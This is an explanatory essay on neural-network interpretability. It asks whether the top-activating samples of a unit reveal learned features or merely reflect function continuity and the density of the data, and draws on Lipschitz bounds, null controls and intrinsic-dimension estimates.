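# Whether maximally activating samples reveal learned features or reflect input density and function continuity

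## What are maximally activating samples, and what are they taken to show?

Maximally activating samples are the inputs in a dataset that produce the highest output from a chosen part of a neural network. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks, use them to find out what that part does. They run a large set of images or texts through the network, keep the few that score highest, and look for something these have in common. If the top images all show dogs, researchers usually conclude that this part of the network detects dogs, though that conclusion is less certain than the images make it seem.

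### Units, directions and representation space

A neural network computes its output in layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. A unit is one of those numbers, treated as a function of the network's input. Its value on an image *x* is called its activation, *a*(*x*). *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) defines a concept as a function too. The concept "dog", for example, assigns to each image the probability that it contains a dog. Asking whether a unit represents a concept then means asking how closely the two functions agree.

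Most of the early image work used convolutional networks, in which a filter slides across the image and outputs a grid of values, one for each position. Bau Lab's course page *Neuron Interpretation* notes that some researchers use "neuron" for the whole grid, while others call the grid a channel and reserve "neuron" for a single position in it. To rank images by a channel, researchers have to reduce the grid to a single number, such as its highest value.

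The activations of all the units in a layer on an image *x* form a vector, φ(*x*), and the space of such vectors is the layer's representation space. Two photographs can differ in almost every pixel and still lie close together in this space. A direction in the space is a combination of units with weights *v*, and its value on an image is the inner product ⟨φ(*x*), *v*⟩. A single unit is the direction with one weight of 1 and the rest 0. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article about the image classifier GoogLeNet, describes units as the basis vectors of the space. It is an open question whether they are easier to interpret than other directions.

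### Two ways of finding preferred inputs

The simpler method ranks a dataset. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, wrote it as

$$x' = \arg\max_{x \in \mathcal{I}} \langle \phi(x), e_i \rangle$$

where *I* is a set of images that the network did not train on and *e*ᵢ is the vector that picks out unit *i*. Putting any other vector *v* in place of *e*ᵢ gives the top sample of a direction. In practice researchers keep the *k* highest-scoring inputs, and *k* is often nine. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, displayed the nine strongest activations of each channel where they might have shown only the strongest, because they wanted to see how far an input could vary and still excite the channel.

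The other method, activation maximisation or feature visualisation, constructs an input. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, state the problem as finding the *x* that maximises *a*(*x*), where *x* now ranges over every possible image. The basic procedure starts from random noise and repeats one step:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \epsilon \, \frac{\partial a(x_t)}{\partial x_t}$$

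The derivative gives, for each pixel, how fast the activation rises as the pixel's value rises, and ε sets the size of the step. Only the image changes, while the network's weights stay fixed. Without constraints, the result is usually high-frequency noise that activates the unit strongly but doesn't resemble anything recognizable, so researchers add a constraint that favors natural-looking images, which also influences what the resulting images show.

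Ranking avoids that difficulty because its images are real, but it can return only what the dataset contains, and real images contain many things at once. Nguyen and his co-authors give the example of a unit whose top image shows a bird on a branch. We can't tell from the image alone whether the bird or the branch caused the activation. *Feature Visualization* recommends optimisation because it can separate the causes of an activation from things that merely accompany them.

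### Nine dog faces

Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015) give an example in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*. They trained a network similar to AlexNet, an early image classifier, on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. The network's fifth convolutional layer has 256 channels, each a 13-by-13 grid of values. For each channel, they found the nine patches of training images that activated it most. The patches for channel 2 showed dog faces.

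Researchers usually infer from such a display that the channel detects dog faces. They reason that nine images picked at random would almost never all show a dog's face, so something must account for the agreement, and the obvious explanation is that the channel responds to dog faces. They then label the channel a "dog face detector" and use that label in further accounts of how the network tells one class from another.

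Yosinski and colleagues had reason to distrust the label. Their software plots activations live while a user changes the input, and on one webcam picture channel 2 was also active on the flowers on a blanket, although none of its top nine images contains a flower. Channel 151 in the same layer had only human faces in its top nine, but it was also active on the faces of a cat and a lion.

The reasoning is older than these networks. In 1958, the physiologists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel had been recording for hours from one cell in a cat's visual cortex. *The life of the cortical column* recounts that when they slid a glass slide with a black dot into the ophthalmoscope, the cell suddenly fired "like a machine gun". It was responding to the oriented edge of the slide, not to the dot. Later experimenters found cells that fired for faces, and one that fired for the actress Halle Berry.

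Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, describe how neuroscientists first proposed such cells to explain how the brain represents objects, and later turned to what many cells encode jointly. They argue that research on image networks followed a very similar path, from single units that seemed to detect objects to doubts about whether single units were the right thing to study. One response to those doubts was the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a model that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions. Each direction, or latent, is treated as a candidate feature. Researchers still interpret latents as they did units, by looking at the samples that activate them most, which are passages of text in language models and image patches in models that take images. *NeuronEye* (2026), which groups sparse latents of a vision-language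 model into concepts, displays the top-activating patches of individual latents and takes them to illustrate that many latents correspond to "localized and semantically coherent visual patterns".

### Three claims in one inference

"This channel detects dog faces" bundles together three claims, and the evidence for one need not be evidence for the next.

One claim is that the samples are coherent. This depends partly on who compares the nine images, so they can seem unrelated for reasons that have nothing to do with the unit. Zeiler and Fergus show a channel whose nine patches appear to have little in common until one notices the grass in the background. The method of choosing images can also make coherence easier to find. *LLM-assisted Concept Discovery* (2024) automates the whole procedure. The algorithm collects the images on which a neuron's activation reaches a threshold, searches them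 for a group with high average similarity according to CLIP (a model that places images and captions in a common space), and prompts a multimodal language model to name what the group shares. Because the second step selects for coherence, a coherent group is weaker evidence about the neuron than an equally coherent set of plain top samples would be.

Another claim is that the unit responds to the shared property. This concerns the unit's behaviour on all inputs, and *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations* mentions a common practical criterion for it: a neuron represents a concept if its activation can successfully classify that concept. The top nine images barely test this. If the channel were inactive on most of the dog faces in ImageNet and strongly active on many flowers, it would classify dog faces badly, but its top nine images could still be the same nine dogs. The shared property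 may also be misidentified. *Feature Visualization* describes a unit whose optimised image suggested the tops of dogs' heads, with both eyes visible. When the optimisation also rewarded differences between images, some of the results had no eyes, and fur texture was the better description. The dataset examples fit this description and included a spoon with a colour and texture close to dog fur.

The last claim is that training produced the response. Every unit has a top nine, even in a network with random weights, so this claim needs a comparison with untrained units, which a display of top samples does not include. Zeiler and Fergus come closest to making one. They followed the strongest activation of selected channels through training and found that the upper layers developed fully only after 40 to 50 passes through the data. This shows that training changes which image ranks first, but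 not that the top images were less coherent before. Yosinski and colleagues suggest that a face detector might develop, although ImageNet has no class for faces, because faces provide partial information that is useful for other classifications. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing that the unit responded to faces.

### Two explanations of the same nine images

According to the learned-feature explanation, the top images look alike because training made the unit respond to what they share. For example, dog faces help distinguish ImageNet classes, so gradient descent adjusted the weights until some channel responded to them, and the images that activate that channel most are therefore dog faces.

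The continuity explanation does not require any of this. A continuous function changes little when its input changes little. If the dataset is dense, it contains many images close to the one with the highest activation (the peak), and their activations must also be high. These images are therefore likely to be among the top samples, and they look like the peak because they are near it. If the peak is a dog's face, the other top samples will be dog faces too.

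If ten thousand thermometers were spread over a country on a summer afternoon, the nine highest readings might well come from one small district, because temperature varies smoothly from place to place. Those nine thermometers might share a postcode, but that would not show that temperature depends on postcode. However, two distant towns can be almost equally hot, and then the top nine come from both. Similarly, continuity makes inputs near the peak score highly, but it does not stop distant inputs from scoring as high. How much continuity can explain depends on how smooth real networks are and how densely real data fill the input space.

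Both explanations predict the nine dog faces, but they make different predictions about other dog faces. If the channel has learned the property, a black pug in profile and a white poodle seen from the front should both activate it, however different the photographs are. If continuity is the only cause, activation should fall with distance from the peak, and the top samples should share whatever near neighbours share, including pose, lighting and background. Continuity would also give the same kind of result for a smooth function that had learned nothing about dogs. The continuity explanation applies only to ranking, because an image made by gradient ascent does not depend on having neighbours in a dataset.

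Inputs can be near each other in pixel space or in representation space, and training shapes which inputs are near in representation space. If the network as a whole has learned to place dog faces close together there, almost any smooth function on that space could have a top nine full of dogs. The similarity among those images would come from learning, but not from anything this particular unit had learned.

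### The missing null hypothesis

Choosing between the explanations requires saying what top samples would look like if the unit had learned nothing, which interpretability papers have often left out. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argue that the field's main impediment is a shortage of falsifiable hypotheses, including "a lack of concrete null and alternative outcomes". In one of their two case studies, on single units, they argue that pictures of a neuron's preferred input encourage three assumptions that researchers too rarely check: that the picture is representative of the neuron's behaviour, that the neuron is responsible for a definite part of the task, and that its behaviour is representative of the network's.

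Their other case study concerns saliency methods, which are meant to mark the parts of an image that mattered most to a network's decision. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues tested several of these methods with a null control, resetting all the network's weights, and found that many still produced nearly the same map. An edge detector, which doesn't use a network at all, often produced similar maps too. The maps had looked convincing because edges look meaningful to people.

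Leavitt and Morcos then strengthen one hypothesis in stages. The first version, "Feature-selective neurons are the foundation of DNN function" (a DNN is a deep neural network), cannot be refuted because "foundation" has no definite meaning. The next version predicts that feature-selective neurons should exist if selectivity for features matters, which is testable but weak. They ask whether the baseline is the number of such neurons expected by chance, whether exceeding that number would mean anything, and whether selective neurons might exist even if selectivity did not matter. A better version predicts that ablating (silencing) selective neurons lowers the network's accuracy.

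The strong version predicts how much ablation should lower accuracy and on which images. For example, ablating curve-selective neurons should lower accuracy on images of round objects, in proportion to how selective the neurons are. It also includes a competing prediction. If the network relies more on selectivity spread across many neurons, removing activity along a curve-selective direction should do more damage than ablating single units.

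A coherent set of top samples belongs at the weak stage of this sequence because it shows that a unit with a certain appearance exists. The strong version improves on this mainly by addressing whether the network uses the unit. The paper's questions about the baseline are more useful for judging whether top samples were good evidence about the unit.

About 120 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are dog breeds, so nine images drawn at random would all show dogs, as channel 2's top nine do, only about once in 200 million draws. But random draws are what one would expect of a function with no continuity, so the continuity explanation also predicts that the top nine will be more alike than random images. Testing that explanation requires comparing channel 2's images with the top nine of a comparably smooth function that has learned nothing about dogs.

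*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) renews this demand. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis that did not correct for the number of tests found apparently significant brain responses. The paper reproduces the effect with BERT, a language model, using random weights, so the model had learned nothing. Some components of its activations on 300 film-review sentences still correlated with whether the reviews were positive or negative. A standard correction for multiple tests should remove correlations that weak. According to the paper, the harder cases are effects that are large compared with chance but not compared with a randomised network. Nine matching dogs could be such an effect. The paper's basic remedy is to apply the same method to the same architecture with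 random weights and compare the findings.

Multiple testing is also a problem for top samples, because researchers look through hundreds or thousands of units and tend to publish the most striking ones. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems, still lists methods for testing many hypotheses at once "when screening thousands of neurons" among those that statisticians could develop for the field.

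## What does continuity imply about inputs near a unit's peak?

Continuity guarantees that inputs close enough to a unit's peak also activate the unit strongly. The continuity explanation also requires that the inputs which activate the unit most are close to the peak. Continuity does not guarantee this, and whether it holds depends on the shape of the function and on how one measures distance between inputs.

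### How fast an activation can change

Continuity alone is too weak for the argument because it permits every possible ranking of a finite dataset, including rankings whose top nine images have nothing in common. It means that a small enough change in the input keeps the change in activation below any chosen bound, but "small enough" may be far smaller than the gap between any two samples. For example, if someone assigns an arbitrary number to each of ten thousand different photographs, some continuous function has exactly those values on those photographs.

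What the argument needs is a limit on how fast the activation can change. A function *a* is Lipschitz continuous if there is a number *L* such that, for every pair of inputs *x* and *y*,

$$|a(x) - a(y)| \le L \, \|x - y\|$$

where ‖*x* − *y*‖ is the distance between them. For a function on a line, the smallest such *L* is the steepest slope. Luo (2025), in *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks*, describes the property as quantifying the worst-case sensitivity of a network's outputs to small changes in its input. One steep region anywhere raises *L* for the whole function, even if the function is almost flat around its peak.

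Every unit in an ordinary image network has a finite *L*. *Adversarial Examples* (2018) credits Szegedy and colleagues with proving this for networks built from ReLU layers (which replace negative values with zero), max-pooling layers and contrast-normalisation layers. Later work covered other common components, such as the sigmoid and softmax functions. Scoring a channel by the highest value in its grid does not increase *L*, because the maximum of several functions with constant *L* cannot change faster than *L*. It is harder to establish whether *L* is small enough in real networks to be useful.

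### From the peak to the k-th sample

Let *x*\* be the top sample and *M* its activation. If another sample *x* lies within distance *r* of *x*\*, the activation can have fallen by at most *L* times *r* on the way there, so

$$a(x) \ge M - L r$$

Now let *d*ₖ₋₁ be the distance from *x*\* to its (*k* − 1)-th nearest neighbour in the dataset. The top sample and those *k* − 1 neighbours make *k* samples, and each of them has an activation of at least *M* − *L d*ₖ₋₁. If *k* samples reach some level, the *k*-th highest activation in the dataset, *a*₍ₖ₎, must reach it too:

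$$a_{(k)} \ge M - L \, d_{k-1}$$

The inequality holds whether or not the function was trained, so it applies to a unit in a trained network, a unit with random weights, or a formula that someone wrote down. Training can change *L*, and how it does so is one of the main questions in Luo's thesis, but *L* is a given in the inequality.

As a one-dimensional example, suppose 10,000 samples lie evenly on the interval from 0 to 1, about 0.0001 apart, and take *M* = 1, *L* = 5 and *k* = 9. Unless the peak is near an end of the interval, its eight nearest neighbours are the four on each side, all within about 0.0004. The ninth-highest activation is therefore at least about 1 − 5 × 0.0004 = 0.998. This is true of every function with that peak value and that *L*, whether smooth or jagged. The activation also can't fall to half its peak in a distance of less than 0.1, so if the peak is at least 0.1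 from both ends, about 2,000 samples around it have activations of 0.5 or more.

The guarantee weakens quickly as the data get sparser or the function gets steeper. With 100 samples instead of 10,000, the eight neighbours lie within about 0.04 and the bound drops to 0.8. With 10,000 samples and *L* = 5,000, it drops to −1, which is uninformative for a unit whose activations are never negative.

The size of *L* is uninformative on its own, because multiplying a unit's activations by ten multiplies both *M* and *L* by ten and leaves the ranking unchanged. *L d*ₖ₋₁ has to be compared with the gap between the peak and an ordinary sample. For example, a ninth activation of 0.998 is remarkable if most samples score near 0, but not if most score 0.997.

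A ranking also doesn't show how steeply a function falls from its peak. The functions 1 − 5|*x* − 0.5| and 1 − 0.001|*x* − 0.5| put all 10,000 samples in the same order, although the first reaches zero at a distance of 0.2 from its peak and the second hardly falls anywhere. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann et al., 2023) makes the related point that two simple functions can share their five or ten highest local peaks and still behave very differently quite near them. Someone who sees only the top nine samples therefore can't determine *L* and has to measure it separately before using the bound.

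### Strong activators need not be neighbours

The inequality implies that a sample near the peak has a high activation. Explaining nine similar images requires the converse, that a sample with a high activation is near the peak, and this can be false for very smooth functions.

Take a function with two equal peaks, at 0.2 and 0.8, each falling away with slope 5:

$$f(x) = \max(0,\; 1 - 5|x - 0.2|,\; 1 - 5|x - 0.8|)$$

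This unit's *L* is again 5. On the same 10,000 samples, five of its top nine lie near one peak and four near the other. The ninth activation is about 0.999, so the bound holds, but the two groups are 0.6 apart. If the samples were photographs, five might show flowers and four dogs.

The number of peaks can be much larger. A function that ripples between 0.95 and 1 with slope 5 has fifty equal peaks in the interval, and its top nine samples come from nine different ripples. Lowering *L* guarantees higher activations near the peak, but it also allows distant samples to score almost as high. In the extreme case of a constant function, *L* is 0, every sample ties, and the top nine can be any nine in the dataset. Smoothness alone therefore cannot explain why top samples resemble each other.

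A further premise about the rest of the function completes the argument. Suppose that every sample further than *R* from *x*\* has an activation below *M* − *L d*ₖ₋₁. At least *k* samples reach that level, and all of them lie within *R* of the peak, so the top *k* do too. In the two-peak example, lowering the second peak from 1 to 0.997 is enough to make all nine top samples come from around the first peak, because the first peak's eight nearest neighbours have activations of about 0.998 or more.

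Dense data is the best case for the continuity explanation, because a rival peak must then almost tie with the highest one to place any sample in the top nine. As samples fill a closed and bounded space ever more densely, with *k* fixed, the top *k* samples of any continuous function with a single highest point all get arbitrarily close to that point. The loose statement that the top samples of "any continuous function" are near neighbours is therefore correct in this limit, provided there are no ties for the highest point.

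Networks have at least one built-in source of near-ties. If researchers score a convolutional channel by its highest value at any position, a dog's face on the left of a photograph and the same face on the right will score about the same, even though the two photographs may differ at most of their pixels. Such a channel has many almost equally high peaks in pixel space.

Wang and Ponce (2022), in *On the Level Sets and Invariance of Neural Tuning Landscapes*, looked for separate peaks directly. They studied 60 units in each of six layers of a ResNet-50 image classifier trained to resist small adversarial changes. They treated each unit's activation as a landscape over the images a generative model can produce. For each unit, they found one peak image by optimisation, then searched for images that looked as different from it as possible while still reaching a chosen fraction of the peak activation.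 These searches started either at the peak or at random points.

If the images at a given activation level formed one connected region, both kinds of search should end equally far from the peak. In every layer Wang and Ponce studied, the searches from random points ended further away, by a factor of about 1.5 in one middle layer and by more in the higher layers. They conclude that the units have several peaks without a ridge connecting them. Around a single peak, however, the activation of units in the layer before the output fell at a similar rate in every direction, which is close to the assumption behind the continuity explanation. The furthest image at a given level was on average only 1.77 times as far from the peak as the nearest.

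These units' activations appear bell-shaped near one peak, with other bell-shaped peaks elsewhere. Concluding that the peaks are separate assumes that a search from the first peak can reach everything connected to it, but an optimiser may fail to do this. The images were also synthetic. A second peak affects a unit's top nine images only if that peak is nearly as high as the first and the dataset contains images close to it.

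Some units have top samples that fall into separate groups. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (2025) shows a channel whose top image patches split about 54% to 44% between two visually distinct groups, while another channel in the same layer responds consistently to dog faces. *NeuronScope* (2026) describes a neuron in the fifth layer of a Llama language model whose activating pieces of text form three well-separated clusters. Nearness to a single peak cannot explain either split, at least in the space where the clusters appear. Both papers chose these units as illustrations, so they show that such units exist but not how common they are. The dog-face channel could reflect either a learned feature or continuity around a single peak.

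### Near in which space?

Both *L* and *d*ₖ₋₁ depend on the choice of distance. *Adversarial Examples* uses Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared differences. Geirhos and colleagues use the largest difference in any single input value. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so the Euclidean distance between two such images can be up to 388 times the largest single difference, and the two values of *L* for the same unit can differ by the same factor. This is not a problem as long as *L* and the distances to the neighbours use the same measure, although changing the measure may change which inputs are the nearest neighbours.

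Measuring distance in a representation instead of in pixels has larger consequences. In an experiment on a monkey's visual cortex, Wang and Ponce evolved images to excite one recorded neuron and arrived at a round, pinkish-red object. Among natural photographs, the neuron also responded strongly to an orange, a green apple and a piece of brown toast. These are fairly close to the peak image and to one another in shape, but far apart in colour, so whether they count as neighbours of the peak depends on the distance measure. For their network units, Wang and Ponce used LPIPS, a measure that is itself based on the features of trained networks.

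In a layer's own representation space, the mathematics becomes simple. A direction with weights *v* is a linear function there, so the difference between its values on two inputs is

$$\langle \phi(x) - \phi(y), v \rangle \le \|v\| \, \|\phi(x) - \phi(y)\|$$

The Lipschitz constant *L* of a linear readout of a layer's activations is the length of its weight vector. For a single unit, *L* is 1. A random direction in the same layer has the same constant if its weight vector also has length 1, so smoothness cannot distinguish the two.

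A linear function has no peak; its value rises steadily along *v*, and the top sample is the one furthest in that direction. Samples with equal activations lie on a flat slice perpendicular to *v*, which may contain samples from opposite sides of the dataset. The top samples will be close together only if the data furthest along *v* form a compact group. Whether samples with similar activations are close together therefore depends on how the data are arranged in the representation, and neither linearity nor the value of *L* guarantees it.

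*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce et al., 2021) reports figures that show how little the bound guarantees in such a space. Each sentence was represented by a vector of 768 numbers from BERT's final layer. Most of these vectors had a length of about 14, and the outputs of single neurons typically fell between −1 and 1. Since *L* is 1, a sentence at distance *r* from the top sentence can have an activation up to *r* lower. The usual range of activations is only 2 wide, so the bound rules out nothing in that range once *r* reaches 2. Two vectors of length 14 lie within 2 of each other only if they point in almost the same direction, with a cosine of about 0.99 or more between them.

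The worst case is rare, however, because it requires the whole difference between two sentences to lie along the neuron's axis. If the difference is spread evenly over all 768 axes, two sentences at distance 5 differ by only about 0.18 on each neuron. Near neighbours can thus have similar activations on most neurons even where the inequality gives no useful bound. The continuity explanation is therefore more plausible as a claim about typical cases than as a theorem.

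As a function of the pixels, the activation along a direction *v* has a Lipschitz constant of at most ‖*v*‖ times that of φ, the map from image to representation. Training produced φ, so which images are near neighbours in representation space already depends partly on what the network learned.

Bolukbasi and colleagues explain the patterns in BERT's top sentences in a way similar to the continuity explanation. They distinguish global concepts, which become more common as one moves along some direction, from local concepts, which exist only as clusters. If mathematics were a local concept, the neighbours of a sentence about mathematics would also be about mathematics, but no direction would lead to more and more mathematics. They propose that the pattern people find in a neuron's top sentences is often such a cluster.

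Their test compares the distances among a neuron's top sentences with the distances from those sentences to their nearest neighbours in the original space. They note that if the distances match, the coherence could come from either a local or a global concept. A mismatch would be more informative, because something besides local coherence would have to explain the pattern.

### Three claims about the same nine images

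"The top samples are just near neighbours" can mean that any smooth function on these data would have given a similar result. In that case, "near" must refer to a distance that training did not shape, such as pixel distance. This would be plausible if the dataset contained ten photographs of the same dog taken seconds apart, since a smooth function that peaked on one would tend to score the others highly. The other nine photographs' high scores would then be evidence about the dataset rather than the network.

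Continuity alone does not guarantee that a unit's top-activating inputs resemble each other. For example, the brightness of one corner pixel is a smooth function of a photograph, with a Lipschitz constant of 1, but its top nine photographs may share only a white corner. The claim is more defensible for typical smooth functions, but defending it requires specifying which functions count as typical. Units in the same architecture with random weights are one candidate, but a random network also responds more strongly to some inputs than others, so even that choice is not neutral.

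A more modest objection is that training made the layer as a whole group dog faces, so any direction in it would have given similarly coherent top samples. Random directions in the same layer would support this objection if their top samples were as coherent as the channel's. Incoherent top samples from an untrained network would not refute it, because under this objection the grouping also comes from training.

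The same objection applies to sparse autoencoders (SAEs). *activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a post on the Alignment Forum, warns that methods which decompose activations without examining the model's computations may struggle to separate properties of the model from properties of the input distribution. In one example, the activations lie along a curve in a ten-dimensional space. An SAE with 500 latents might divide the curve into many tiny segments, with only a few latents active on each. Each latent's top samples would then be neighbours on the curve and would probably look coherent, even if the model didn't use the divisions between segments.

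A label such as "dog face detector" usually implies that the unit is special. For that to be true, the unit's top samples must be coherent to a degree, or in a respect, that the top samples of most directions in the same layer are not. This is compatible with continuity, since a special unit is as continuous as any other. A channel might be the only direction in its layer with dog faces at the top, and those nine faces might also be near neighbours in representation space. Finding that the top samples are neighbours therefore doesn't refute the claim, but it means their coherence could have a cause that other directions share.

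## Are networks smooth enough, and data dense enough, for the argument to hold?

With *k* = 9, *L d*ₖ₋₁ is the most the activation can fall between the peak and its eighth-nearest neighbour. The lower bound on the ninth-highest activation is useful only if this product is small compared with the unit's usual range of activations. In pixel space, the values of *L* that researchers can guarantee for real networks are so large that the bound rules nothing out. The slopes they measure between real photographs are much smaller, but most photographs are far apart.

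### Multiplying the layers

Szegedy and colleagues bounded AlexNet one layer at a time. A convolutional layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix, adds a constant and replaces negative values with zero. The matrix stretches the distance between two inputs by at most its largest singular value, and the other two steps never increase it, so the largest singular value serves as a Lipschitz constant for the layer. For the five convolutional layers, they obtained 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5 and 11. If one layer stretches distances by up to 2.75 and the next by up to 10, the two together stretch them by at most 27.5. For all five layers,

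$$L \le 2.75 \times 10 \times 7 \times 7.5 \times 11 \approx 15{,}900$$

The three fully connected layers that follow have bounds of 3.12, 4 and 4, which brings the figure for the whole network to about 790,000.

A unit in the fifth layer is one coordinate of that layer's output, so its slope is also at most 15,900. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1 and each of a photograph's 150,528 values changes by one grey level out of 255. This moves the photograph a distance of about 1.5, so the unit's activation could change by up to about 24,000 under the bound. Nobody could see the difference between the two photographs, yet the bound barely limits the activation of the second.

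Such a product is usually far too high. For example, if one layer stretches its input tenfold horizontally and leaves the vertical alone, and the next layer does the reverse, each has a constant of 10. The product is 100, but no pair of inputs ends up more than ten times as far apart. The product is exact only if each layer maps the direction it stretches most onto the direction the next layer stretches most.

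Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, calculated the effect of this misalignment in an idealised network where each layer stretches one direction much more than any other, and these directions are random. Each activation step between layers lowers the true constant by a factor of about π. A five-layer network has four such steps, so the product is about 100 times too high. Real layers also stretch other directions substantially, which makes the correction smaller. They also proved that computing the exact constant is NP-hard even for a two-layer network, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist and researchers have to estimate the constant.

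### Slopes at and between real photographs

*On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) compares three estimates of the Lipschitz constant for another trained copy of AlexNet, up to its last convolutional layer. The first, the product of the layer bounds, was 2,510. The second, the steepest slope in any direction at any of 500 ImageNet photographs, was 1.44. The third, the largest ratio of output distance to input distance among a million random pairs of ImageNet photographs, was 0.0073. For GoogLeNet, a deeper network, the product was about 10 trillion and the largest ratio between pairs was 0.048. Pixel values ran from 0 to 255, so these figures are comparable with one another but not with those of Szegedy and colleagues.

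The local slope of 1.44 is about 200 times the slope between pairs of photographs because it is the slope over a tiny distance in the steepest direction. That direction varies from photograph to photograph, and the average slope fell when the researchers moved further along it. A second photograph is much further away and very unlikely to lie in exactly that direction.

The continuity explanation depends on the slope between a peak and its nearest neighbours in the dataset, which neither measurement captures. This slope cannot exceed the steepest local slope along the line between them, and it may well be higher than the slope between random pairs, which are further apart. Anyone with the dataset and the network could compute it for a given unit by taking the same ratio between the peak and its nearest neighbours.

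In larger networks, the guaranteed bound on the slope is also far above the measured slope. In *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, Khromov and Singh (2023) found that for ResNet50 the product of layer bounds exceeded the steepest local slope by about 40 orders of magnitude. For the smaller ResNet18, the largest local slope they computed across all ImageNet training images was roughly 280.

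Khromov and Singh tested whether the network is much steeper between photographs than at them. They took the 1,000 photographs where its slope was steepest, averaged them in pairs and measured the slopes at these blends. The distribution shifted upwards by less than a factor of two. They also trained a small network on 45 points in a plane, where they could sample the whole space. The largest slope across a million sample points was 144, close to the 136 at the training points, while the product of layer bounds was 389. Local slopes at the data therefore seem to be a fair guide to slopes in the region around it.

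Training makes networks steeper. In small fully connected networks, Khromov and Singh found that the largest local slope grew 63-fold during training at one width and 40-fold at a much greater width. Part of this growth may be a change of scale, because the usual classification loss rewards ever larger outputs, and a change of scale would not affect rankings. But slopes also grew when they trained with squared error, which does not reward ever larger outputs. A network with random weights may therefore be smoother than the trained network, in which case continuity should constrain its activations more.

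For transformers, the architecture behind current language models and many image models, the product is not finite. Standard attention layers multiply quantities that each depend on the input, so their slope grows without limit as inputs grow. Real inputs are bounded, which keeps the slope finite in practice. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) modifies the architecture so that a bound exists and tries to keep it low. A language model with 145 million parameters could match the ordinary baseline, which predicts 39.4% of next tokens correctly, only with a bound of 10²⁶⁴. A version with a bound of 10 predicted 21.2% correctly. The bound of 10²⁶⁴ is again a worst case that the model may never come near, but the experiment suggests that a useful guarantee of smoothness brings a large loss of accuracy.

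### Tiny changes with large effects

A network's output does change steeply in some directions. Szegedy and colleagues searched for adversarial examples, which are inputs with a small, deliberately chosen change that makes the network misclassify them. They looked for the smallest change *r* to an image *x* that would make the network assign *x* + *r* to a chosen wrong class, while keeping all pixel values between 0 and 1. They succeeded with every image they tried. For 64 randomly chosen examples on AlexNet, the average change per pixel value was 0.0065, or less than two grey levels out of 255. The altered images they display look unchanged, but the network classified them as ostriches.

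Random changes to an image cause far fewer errors than changes chosen to mislead the network. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, chosen changes averaging 0.058 per pixel made one small network misclassify every training image. Random noise almost twice as large caused no errors in that network, and noise five times as large caused errors on 5% of the images.

These experiments recorded the predicted class, not the activations of hidden units. But the prediction depends on the image only through the hidden layers, so some hidden activations must change enough to alter it. A unit's activation can therefore fall sharply very close to its peak, and these networks are poorly described as smooth in the strict sense that the bound requires.

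Adversarial examples weaken the continuity explanation less than one might expect. Szegedy and colleagues suggest that they have extremely low probability, and so almost never appear in a test set, even though one lies close to nearly every image. The nine top samples come from a dataset, where two photographs of the same scene differ by camera noise or a slight movement, not by a change optimised against the network. If such differences behave like random noise, the activations for the two photographs will usually be close.

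### How far away is the nearest neighbour?

The density premise has its own difficulty, which comes from the number of dimensions. Suppose *n* points fill a cube of side 1 evenly in *d* dimensions. Each point's share of the volume is 1/*n*, and a small cube with that volume has side *n*^(−1/*d*). The typical distance *r* from a point to its nearest neighbour scales in the same way:

$$r \sim n^{-1/d}$$

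For ImageNet's training set of about 1.28 million photographs, the formula gives the following values. The last column uses the same reasoning to compare the nearest neighbour with a distant one.

| Dimensions | *n*^(−1/*d*) for 1.28 million points | Data needed to halve the distance | Distance to the 10,000th neighbour, relative to the nearest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0009 | 4 times as much | 100 |
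| 10 | 0.25 | about 1,000 times | 2.5 |
| 26 | 0.58 | 67 million times | 1.4 |
| 40 | 0.70 | 1.1 trillion times | 1.3 |

The formula omits a factor that depends on the dimension, so each row's distance is easier to compare with the spread of the data than with the distances in other rows. In 10 dimensions, a point's nearest neighbour is about a fifth as far away as a randomly chosen point, and in 40 dimensions it is roughly half as far.

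The last column shows a difficulty for the continuity explanation. In 40 dimensions, the 10,000th-nearest sample is only about 1.3 times as far from the peak as the nearest. If activation fell steadily with distance, thousands of varied samples would have similar activations, and small irregularities in the function would determine which ones reached the top nine, making the selection more or less arbitrary.

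A photograph has 150,528 values, but photographs do not fill the space of possible pixel values. Nearly all random settings of the pixels look like static. The relevant number is the intrinsic dimension, which is roughly the number of variables one would need to describe the data. Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, estimated it from the distances between neighbours. If *T*ⱼ(*x*) is the distance from image *x* to its *j*-th nearest neighbour, the estimate at *x* is

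$$m(x) = \frac{k-1}{\ln\frac{T_k(x)}{T_1(x)} + \dots + \ln\frac{T_k(x)}{T_{k-1}(x)}}$$

In many dimensions, a point's neighbours all lie at similar distances, as in the last column of the table, so the ratios are close to 1, their logarithms are small and the estimate is large. Pope and colleagues combined the local estimates and obtained 26 to 43 for ImageNet, depending on how many neighbours they used, from 3 to 20. They obtained 13 to 26 for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and 7 to 13 for MNIST. As a check, they made pictures of basenji dogs with a generative model, varying only ten of its inputs, and the estimates settled near ten.

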